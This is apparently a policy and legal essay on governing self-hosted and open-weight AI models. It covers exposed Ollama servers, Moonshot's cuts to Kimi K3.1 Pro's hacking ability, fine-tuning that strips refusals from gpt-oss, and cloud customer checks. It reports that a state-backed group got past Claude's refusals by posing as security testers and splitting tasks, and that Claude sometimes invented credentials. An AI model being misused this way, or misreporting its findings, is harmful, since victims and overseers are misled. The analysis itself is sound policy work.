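An open server does not normally show visitors the owner's conversations, because Ollama answers each request separately. But in May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw that let outsiders read Ollama's working memory. According to GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), which reproduces Cyera's findings, that memory contained users' prompts. Ollama has released a fix, which protects only owners who install it.

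Strangers may also reach the owner's documents. Rapid7 found that 28% of the open servers had a type of model often used to search collections of text, and it suspects that many were connected to internal company files. A law firm that chose self-hosting to keep client files away from OpenAI could expose those files to strangers.

More than 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS study advertised tool calling, which lets a model ask other software to do something, such as run code or look up a file. SentinelLABS considers tool calling the most serious risk when a server has no login. The percentage probably overstates the danger, because Ollama's label shows only that a model supports tool calling, and a separate program has to carry out the model's requests. A stranger who connects to a model with no such program can only get text from it.

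Cornelißen reports that outsiders had probably left entries in the model lists of 4,209 of Rapid7's 7,675 servers, or 54.8%. On 55 servers, the entries referred to sensitive files, such as password files. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* points out that Rapid7 only read the lists, so it could not tell whether anyone had stolen data.

Strangers can find an exposed model server within hours. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) reports that his company put 14 decoy model servers online and received the first malicious request within five hours. Over four weeks, each decoy averaged about 1,100 requests a day. Most requests only checked what was on the server, and only about 6% of the addresses that connected ever sent a request to generate anything.

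Rapid7 found that 79% of the open Ollama servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's own cloud. If the owner of such a server has signed in to a paid account, strangers may be able to use that account at her expense. When the owner uses a cloud model herself, she isn't self-hosting it, even if Ollama is installed on her laptop. Her prompt goes to Ollama's servers, which makes Ollama her host.

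### A host without knowing it

If a stranger uses the model on someone's home computer, the owner has in effect become a host, but without the usual terms of use, accounts to ban or staff to review alerts. The owner probably keeps no useful record of what strangers ask, and a victim has no abuse contact to write to.

Criminals have reasons to prefer an exposed Ollama server to ChatGPT. SentinelLABS notes that they can use it to produce spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense, with no company watching for misuse. If the server can also act on other websites, the criminals' traffic may appear to come from an ordinary household. In October 2026, Markovic reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that attackers had built an AI agent to take over exposed models and use them to steal login details.

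This owner, like a host that cannot read prompts, would rarely learn of anything she had to report. Under Canada's Bill C-34, she could not give the regulator an accurate number of users. A duty to monitor would do more harm than good. To comply, she would first have to discover that strangers were using her machine, and then read what they wrote when she could shut them out instead.

SentinelLABS calls the wider problem a "governance inversion", in which responsibility is spread across thousands of homes and small server rooms, while nearly all of them depend on a few model families from a small number of developers. SentinelLABS therefore wants developers to keep monitoring for problems after release and to coordinate responses to misuse. That could help with a dangerous model, but a developer that only publishes weights can't add a login to someone else's server.

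### What the court decided about open Wi-Fi

Courts have dealt with people whose equipment strangers used for illegal purposes. Tobias McFadden, a shop owner in Germany, offered free Wi-Fi without a password to attract customers. In 2010 somebody used it to share music illegally. Sony, which held the rights, tried to make McFadden responsible, and a Munich court asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law allowed.

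According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 99/16* (2016), Sony could not claim damages from McFadden because he was an intermediary that merely passed on other people's information. But a national court could order him to protect the network with a password and to make users identify themselves before they received the password. The court could not order him to monitor what they sent, and it had to consider milder measures before ordering him to shut the connection down completely.

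The exemption from damages had three conditions, which the Digital Services Act has since adopted. An accidental host would probably fail to meet one of them.

| Condition | McFadden's Wi-Fi | An open model server |
|---|---|---|
| The owner did not start the transmission | Met | Met, because the stranger sends the prompt |
| The owner did not choose who receives the information | Met | Met, because the answer goes to whoever asked |
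| The owner did not choose or change the information | Met | Probably not met, because the owner's model writes the answer |

The Court treated the free Wi-Fi as a commercial service because it advertised a shop, whereas a woman who opens her home server by mistake gains nothing from its visitors. She may therefore not be providing a service in the legal sense. In that case, she could not rely on the exemption, but a victim would still need a legal ground for suing her.

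The Court's remedy, a password, suits an accidental host better than its exemption does. It would stop strangers from using the server without anyone having to read a prompt. It would also be less of a burden to her than it was to McFadden, who had left his network open on purpose, as WILMap's *Tobias Mc Fadden v Sony Music Entertainment Germany GmbH* notes.

The Pirate Party had a good point when it complained that the ruling would close down open, password-free Wi-Fi networks in Europe (IP-Watch, 2016). Travellers and people without a home connection benefit from those networks, and making users identify themselves ends their anonymity. It is hard to make the same case for a server that its owner never meant to share, though the case would be stronger if a hobbyist deliberately offered a free model to her neighbours.

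### Secure the machine, or act on a warning?

One option is to rely on ordinary negligence law. Suppose a criminal uses an open server to write a fraudulent email. To sue the server's owner, the victim would first have to find out which server the criminal used, and the email is unlikely to show that. The owner could then argue that she had no relationship with the criminal and no duty to control him, and that he would otherwise have used one of the thousands of other open servers or run a model himself. Negligence law would therefore seldom compensate victims, and such a small risk of being sued would hardly make owners more careful.

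A legal duty to secure the machine would be clearer, and it is fair to ask this of a business, which must already protect the personal data it holds under the GDPR. The duty would be hard to enforce against private owners. The median address in the study by Xu and colleagues was open on only five days, so many servers would be gone before an authority identified their owners. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the servers it studied, depending on the method. A fine would also be harsh for someone who had followed a published guide and believed her firewall was keeping strangers out.

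A duty to act on notice seems the best fit for a private owner. Once she receives a credible warning that her server is open, she would have to close it or add a login within a reasonable time. Before that, she would owe only ordinary care, since most people don't know how to check their own network. Anyone who ignored a clear warning would have little excuse.

A researcher who finds an open server usually sees only an internet address and so doesn't know whom to warn. Pogorelec describes the same problem with exposed industrial equipment, where public records often name the mobile carrier instead of the operator. But the carrier or cloud company can check whether a machine accepts connections from strangers, without seeing any prompts, and write to the account holder. A cloud company can also disconnect a machine if its owner doesn't respond. Xu and colleagues found that ten providers accounted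 for 47% of all sightings, so an agreement with a few companies would reach a large share of the servers.

*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, on the blog insecurestack, puts the immediate responsibility on cloud companies such as Hetzner, Contabo and OVH. It argues that they attract customers with guides and ready-made templates for self-hosting but don't explain the risks well enough. That complaint is reasonable when a template leaves a server open, but weaker when the customer has rented an empty machine and set up everything herself.

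### Would safer defaults do more?

Ollama is safe by default because it starts out closed to other machines. Xu and colleagues trace the exposure to other common setups. Many people run Ollama in Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs, and the standard instructions make it reachable from outside. Online tutorials also tell readers to open Ollama to other devices. Another company's software can override the default too. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how a product from chipmaker Nvidia exposed Ollama without a login on Windows computers.

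The most useful change would therefore be a login that switches on automatically whenever Ollama accepts connections from other machines. People who use it on a single computer would notice no difference. Others would have to enter a password on each device, and some programs that connect to Ollama would stop working until their makers updated them. These problems are small compared with the work of tracing thousands of owners one by one.

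A new default would do little for servers that are already open. Xu and colleagues found that, for each known flaw they examined, at most 2.9% of the addresses running a vulnerable version had moved to a fixed one by the end of the study. But the share of servers without one 2025 security fix fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones usually ran newer software. A safer default would presumably spread in the same way, though more slowly than servers are replaced, because some new servers start out with old versions. The most common version over the whole year dated from 2024.

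Lawmakers can also regulate the maker of a program more easily than its users. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require commercial software to come with secure default settings. It exempts open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. Ollama is free and open-source, but the company behind it also sells access to cloud models, so the software may not qualify for the exemption.

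A safer default and warnings from network providers would together probably reduce accidental hosting more than any duty on the owners, and Xu and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. Neither measure would stop someone who wants strangers to use her model. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard instructions that remove a model's safety restrictions, but a scan cannot show which owners left their servers open on purpose.

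## Kimi K3.1 Pro and what a developer can do before releasing weights

A developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public, so any duty it has to prevent misuse must apply before release.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and at first offered it only as a hosted service. Before releasing the weights, the company made the model worse at hacking. It released the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

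### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot noticed that the model got better at breaking into software as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it that. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) attributes this to computer security material in the general training text and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming material.

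It then measured the effect by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in real programs, such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts per flaw to take control of the program. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
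| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the gain K3.1 Pro would otherwise have made over its predecessor (9.5 of 57.2 points). The released model fails about twice as often as the uncut version, which might slow an attacker down, but an attacker can usually try again.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The cuts met that standard, since Moonshot ranks the model behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. They also lowered the model's cyber capability from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it. But the same standard lets open-weight models become steadily more dangerous, as long as another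 company reaches each level of capability first.

Offering the model as a hosted service first also gives outsiders time to test it. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies examined the previous model before its weights were due, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. For K3.1 Pro, the promised release date for the weights was only 12 days after the announcement.

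### Filtering from the start

A more thorough version of Moonshot's method worked much better in an experiment on biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on the complete data and the others on data from which they had first removed text related to biological threats.

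The filter searched each document for technical terms on a blocklist and sent any document with at least two of them to a classifier, which determined whether to remove it. This took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

The researchers tested the models on harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous knowledge. They used a public multiple-choice test, but picking the longest answer scored 46% on it, against 25% for random guessing. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version that did not show the choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

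People who download a model can remove its safeguards by training it further. Safeguards added after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps of this retraining. The models trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, probably because they had never learned that material, whereas safeguards added later only hide knowledge the model still has.

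Filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt, so a model with web search may be able to look up what its developer left out of the training data. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text. But they point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model, so the model may add little.

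There are two plausible reasons for Moonshot's weaker result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained Kimi K3, so it began with whatever hacking knowledge K3 had. Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas a model can be useful without most facts about dangerous viruses.

Partial filtering of training data may achieve very little. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it cut several biology-related datasets by about half. The larger model still did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut.

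### Testing the model that an attacker would make

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They retrained gpt-oss to be harmful before its release. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and on hacking challenges from security competitions. On one set of written biology questions, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat human experts. A developer that tests only the model it plans to publish can therefore badly underestimate what others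 could do with it.

OpenAI compared the result with o3, a closed model that it had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at that level can give a novice meaningful help with making a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests but did worse on the other three and in hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High" in either area, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

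OpenAI also considered how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download. In biology, it was only slightly ahead of the best open-weight models from other companies. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain the other companies' models, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated what gpt-oss added.

This comparison makes sense for a single release, because holding back a model that is no more dangerous than one already public prevents little harm. Across many releases, it has the same weakness as Moonshot's standard. The AI company Thinking Machines used a similar test for its Inkling models, though *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls such a finding important but not sufficient. The company would widen access to a model in stages, starting each new stage only when the evidence supports it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes tiers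 of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

### What Anthropic could do as a host

A host can still act after release. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It made the case public in November with *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

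Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers got past its refusals by claiming to be doing legitimate security testing and by splitting the work into tasks that looked innocent.

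Monitoring let the developer end the group's use of those accounts and warn the victims, which it could not have done if it had only published the weights. Monitoring did not prevent all the harm, because the group had already broken into a small number of its targets.

Hosts can also give different users different capabilities. OpenAI's *strengthening cyber resilience* describes a plan to give some security capabilities to everyone and restrict others to trusted users. Moonshot had to choose one level of hacking ability for everyone who downloads the weights, so its cuts to that ability also affect people looking for flaws in their own software.

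### Could a victim sue the publisher?

Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. If the hospital sued the developer for negligence in an American court, it would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, behaved carelessly and caused the damage.

Unlike the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, the hospital could not complain that the developer failed to call the police, so it would have to argue that publishing the weights was careless. The developer would reply that the criminal caused the harm, and courts often accept that defence unless the crime was foreseeable. The developer's own tests might help the hospital here, because a company that has measured its model's hacking ability would struggle to argue that a hacking attack was unforeseeable.

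That gives developers a reason not to test, much as the law can give hosts a reason not to monitor. A court could reduce that incentive by treating a failure to test as careless. This is easier to justify now that OpenAI and Moonshot have published tests of this kind.

The hospital would probably have the most trouble proving causation. It would have to find out which model the criminal used, then show that he could not have done the same damage with another. That would be hard when several capable open-weight models are available. Courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are common after a cyberattack.

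Under product liability law, the hospital would not always have to prove carelessness, but courts have not settled whether weights that a developer gives away count as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot app go ahead, but Character Technologies ran the app itself.

The developer could also argue that somebody else had altered the model. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a moulding machine after the factory had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer did not have to make a safety feature that nobody could remove. Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers*, the same court declined to apply that rule automatically to a forklift whose maker had designed the overhead guard to be removable.

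An open-weight model resembles the forklift in one respect, because its developer publishes the weights partly so that people can change them. But inviting people to adapt a model is not the same as inviting them to remove its refusals. Another difference is that the people injured in those cases were workers using the machines, not victims of a deliberate crime. Under current law, a publisher of weights would probably escape liability for most crimes that strangers commit with them.

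### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, impose duties on developers before anyone is hurt. They apply mainly to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Training the 30-billion-parameter model in the European example took less than 3% of that number.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
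|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Before releasing a model | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model, including a summary of its catastrophic risks | Much the same |
| After a serious safety incident | Tell the state within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Tell the state within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

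Both laws can apply to open-weight models. SB 53 covers making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which fits publishing weights. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, if either could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

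Neither law requires a developer to get permission, or to retrain its model as an attacker would and test the result. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Adding a requirement to test a deliberately retrained version would be useful for open-weight models. The incident rules are less useful for these models, because a publisher may never hear of an incident on somebody else's computer.

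It is also unclear how either state would enforce its law against Moonshot, which is based in Beijing. The Chinese government may have more influence over the company. According to AsiaOne, China proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of AI tools for discovering software flaws. The draft was still open for comment that month.

### The House report and the case for openness

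American politicians have focused more on who uses Chinese models than on what the models' developers do before release. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a report on this use that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November 2026. The report found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

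The chairs call this a security risk and warn that replacing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want America to build more open models of its own.

A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, instead of using Moonshot's hosted service, does not have to send Moonshot its prompts. It might still worry that the model writes insecure code or has hidden flaws, but it can test for some of these problems. The proposed restrictions would do nothing about criminals, who can download the same file.

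Supporters of open weights also make a security argument. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that cyber defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. Moonshot adds that open models can help organisations inspect old programs that seldom get a security review. Saxe shares the chairs' wish for more American open models, though he also thinks companies should make strong hacking capabilities widely available through monitored services.

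He expects attackers to avoid closed models because hosts watch for them and block them. The espionage campaign is a counterexample, since a government-backed group chose Claude anyway. But a group that has lost its accounts has good reason to switch to open weights, so a host's monitoring becomes less valuable as open models improve.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has become less confident in their safety. He had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April 2026, when Anthropic was restricting the model because of its hacking ability. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model he considered about as capable, had been public for over a month without obvious disaster. A wave of serious software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*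 (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

The wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because a flaw that somebody reports and repairs is a success for defenders, even if an AI model found it. Lambert also stresses that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have had to get people to visit it. The argument for openness is weakest for organisations that are slow to install repairs, because attackers can use a flaw against them until they install the repair.

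An attacker also needs more than the weights. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* lists software that lets the model use tools, and enough computing power to run it. K3.1 Pro builds on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

of memory, many times what a laptop has. Most people who want to run K3.1 Pro themselves, whether to protect client files or to break into someone else's, will therefore have to rent the machines from a company that knows who is paying.

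## Montana's Right to Compute Act and rules for rented computers

A company that rents out computers usually doesn't see what its customers ask the models they run on those computers. Montana has made it harder for the state to restrict private computing, while federal officials and California's legislature have tried to make cloud companies check who their customers are.

### What a cloud company can see

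Cloud companies collect no standard set of information about new customers, but they normally ask for an email address and a payment method, according to comments summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The bureau handles export controls for the Commerce Department.

The company can also see which machines a customer rents, how heavily the customer uses them, and how much data goes in and out. These records may suggest what the machines are doing, since training a model keeps many processors busy for weeks, while chatting with one uses them in short bursts. The company can't tell from these records whether a person's questions to the model are harmless or dangerous.

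The customer's own software decrypts the prompts, but the company may be able to copy the machine's memory or disk if a court orders it to, unless the company uses sealed processors like those in Apple's system. With a managed service, the company also runs some of the software and may keep more detailed logs.

When customers rent through a reseller, the cloud company may know only the reseller. The bureau complains that foreign resellers might not record who their customers are, and that hackers can quickly move to another rented machine after an attack.

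### Montana's test for restrictions

Governor Greg Gianforte signed Montana's law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". These resources include hardware, software, networks and services, so the act covers a laptop, a downloaded model and a data centre.

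The wording resembles strict scrutiny, which American courts apply to laws that limit fundamental rights such as free speech. The state must show that the restriction serves a purpose of the highest importance and that no milder measure would work. A rule that burdens thousands of harmless people to stop a few dangerous ones will usually fail if the state could have dealt with the dangerous ones directly.

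The act names some compelling interests, including preventing fraud, protecting people from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes, and stopping nuisances caused by data centres. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could argue that preventing a shooting is also a compelling interest.

The act binds the state, its counties and its towns, but not the federal government. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or write an exception. Its drafters tried to give it more weight by declaring that the property and free-expression rights in Montana's constitution already include a right to compute, but the courts ultimately decide what the constitution means.

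One section requires an AI system's operator to write a risk management policy if the system controls critical infrastructure and makes or strongly influences important decisions. The operator must consider a recognised standard when writing the policy but can write it after switching the system on, and the act sets no deadline or penalty. An earlier version required a way to shut the system down, which would have been more useful in an emergency than a policy.

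### The states that followed or refused

New Hampshire has twice declined to adopt a right to compute. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault report that the state's House killed a constitutional amendment, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that a later bill went to "interim study" instead of becoming law. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) lists similar bills in three other states.

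| State | Measure | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212 | Law since April 2025 |
| New Hampshire | CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | Rejected by the House |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | Sent for further study in May 2026 |
| Ohio | HB 392 | Approved by a House committee in June 2026; the full House had not passed it by August |
| South Carolina | H. 4657 | Introduced, but not advancing in late April 2026 |
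| Virginia | HB 1521 | Introduced, but not advancing in late April 2026 |

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind state agencies and local governments but not the legislature, which could still pass a statute requiring a licence for powerful computers. Montana's act, by contrast, applies to "any law", although a later statute could override it.

### Who wanted the law, and who objects

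Barkley and Chinault, who work for the Abundance Institute, credit the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, with getting the act passed. The Abundance Institute campaigns for similar laws elsewhere. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* quotes the act's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, complaining of "a lot of very bad AI legislation", and links the act to the state's 2023 law protecting cryptocurrency mining.

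According to LSSC, most of the later bills follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts laws for conservative state legislators. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* shows that the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, testified for Ohio's bill. The Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group, testified against it.

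Supporters want the government to punish harmful conduct rather than restrict the tools. Barkley and Chinault imagine a family who learn that their home server is too powerful to run without official approval. They see California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on large AI models, as a step toward such a rule, though they accept that its thresholds were meant for the largest developers. The bill would not have regulated home servers, so their worry is about what later laws might do.

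Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* notes that the laws are appearing as large companies race to build data centres. LSSC, which opposes state limits on local government, objects that most of the bills set a very high legal standard for any local restriction. Montana's exception for nuisances partly answers this objection, because a town could still act against a noisy data centre. The exception would help less with rising electricity prices, which the law does not ordinarily treat as a nuisance.

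The critics have the better argument about scope. A law limited to personal machines would protect the family's server just as well, without giving data centre owners a new way to challenge local rules.

### Checking who rents a computer

The Commerce Department proposed its customer checks on 29 January 2024 under two presidential orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers and one from October 2023 about AI. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text. American cloud companies would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity, including customers on free trials, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

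A company would have collected the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number. It would also have recorded the internet addresses used to reach the account, but not the customer's prompts, and kept these records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Americans were exempt, but a company would have had to make reasonable efforts to confirm that a customer was American, so many Americans would have had to identify themselves too.

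A separate part of the proposal required providers to report to the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the i2Coalition, a trade group for hosting companies, argued that providers should be able to rely on what customers certified about their models. That is reasonable if a cloud company can't see what its customers run, but a hacker would lie on the certification.

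The proposal then stalled. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports (White House, 2025). The 2021 order still appeared in a March 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026), so the department apparently kept its authority to require identity checks. But AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and in June 2026 FDD Action (2026), a national-security advocacy group, was still arguing that cloud companies should have to check their customers.

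The narrower SB 1047 would have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, generally one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Operators would also have had to ask about the customer's business purpose and be able to shut down the customer's machines. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains no customer checks.

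The closest replacement is a federal export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) says the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop customers from getting around export controls by using data centres in third countries.

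A data centre will therefore have to find out who owns its large corporate customers, but the rule does not create a general identity check for individuals. Congress is considering broader powers. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled chips much as it regulates physical exports.

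### Why checks on training miss people who run models

Training a model takes vastly more computation than using it. The 30-billion-parameter model in the European example took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, at six calculations per parameter for each token. Running it takes only about two, because the program no longer has to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a prompt and its answer total 1,000 tokens, the exchange takes

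2 × 30 billion × 1,000 = 6 × 10¹³ calculations.

Training therefore took as much computation as 45 billion exchanges. Someone who asked the model 100 questions a day would need 1.2 million years to use that much.

The result is the same for a much larger model. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 1.4 terabytes of memory, which a customer could get by renting a dozen processors with 141 gigabytes each. If each processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the dozen would have to run for about 660 years to reach SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶, so the bill's customer check would never have applied to this renter.

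It also would not have caught someone who removed a model's refusals. The small retraining run in the European example took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations, which one such processor could finish in twelve and a half hours. Commerce defined training broadly enough to include such a run, but left the technical conditions for a report to later rules.

A lower threshold would cover more people who run models, but most of them would be harmless. A law firm that wants to keep client files away from OpenAI might rent a dozen processors, and so might a criminal. Commerce's identity checks avoided the problem by covering every foreign account, whatever its size. They could have helped police find who rented a machine used in an attack, unless the renter had used a false identity, but they would not have revealed a dangerous prompt beforehand.

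### Would three measures survive in Montana?

Courts have not yet applied Montana's test to a licence for graphics cards, identity checks for large rentals or compulsory monitoring software. The analysis below is based on the act's wording and on how American courts usually apply strict scrutiny.

A requirement to hold a licence to own a powerful graphics card would almost certainly fail under the act. The act's definition of a government action includes a "permit", and a card kept at home is the clearest case of private ownership. Montana could argue that preventing cyberattacks or biological attacks is a compelling interest, and a court would probably agree. But most people buy these cards for games, video or research, and the state could punish misuse without licensing every owner. Licensing would also do little to stop a criminal who rented a machine in another state.

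Identity checks for large rentals have the best chance of surviving a challenge under the act. Montana would first argue that the act does not apply, since a customer who shows identification can still use the machine. The act defines government actions as those that restrict use by a resource's "owner or invitees", and it is unclear whether a paying cloud customer is an invitee. If the act does apply, the state would have to explain why the payment details that companies already collect are not enough. Its best evidence would be cases where investigators traced an attack to a rented machine and then found a false name or an uncooperative reseller.

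The check would be easier to defend if it applied only to very large rentals, collected little information and did not inspect prompts. But a high threshold would miss most people who only run models, making it harder to show that the check is "demonstrably necessary" to prevent crimes they might commit. A federal identity check would not have to meet this standard, because Montana's act does not bind the federal government.

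A requirement to run monitoring software on private machines would probably fail in court even if the software looked only for planned killings. The software would examine everyone's conversations to find a few dangerous people, who could remove it or use a computer without it. If police already suspect someone, they can ask a judge for a warrant to search that person's computer, and a court would probably see that as less restrictive. The requirement would be vulnerable even without the Right to Compute Act, because Montana's constitution protects individual privacy and allows the state to infringe it only for a compelling interest. Owners could also cite the emphasis on the home in *Stanley v. Georgia*.

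## Arguments for and against tying the duty to whoever runs the model

Montana's act limits what the state can demand of people who own or rent computers, but it leaves open whether hosts should have duties that self-hosters do not. Legislators elsewhere in the United States have few precedents. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* points out that American law does not require chatbot companies to tell the police about violence their systems flag.

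### Why a host might owe more

The case for treating hosts differently has four premises.

1. Someone who can see a serious danger and act on it at little cost should do so.
2. A host can usually see prompts, and it can close an account or call the police.
3. A host invites the public to use its model and usually profits from it, so it can fairly bear the cost of precautions.
4. A person who runs a model only for herself could meet the same duty only by watching herself or by letting somebody else watch her home.

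The conclusion is that hosts should have the duty and self-hosters should not.

Different people defend different parts of this argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, stresses profit in *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), citing leaked documents that show Meta was training chatbots to message users first so that they would return. The group wants Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies, covering foreseeable harm to minors. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want Canada to regulate "consumer-facing" chatbots, which leaves out a model that someone runs for herself. Vasudeva, in *The Model Isn’t The Problem*, defends the premise about the home. When policymakers ask him whether anyone could track which models people download and what they do with them, he answers that nobody should try, because monitoring people's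 own devices would be disproportionate in a liberal democracy.

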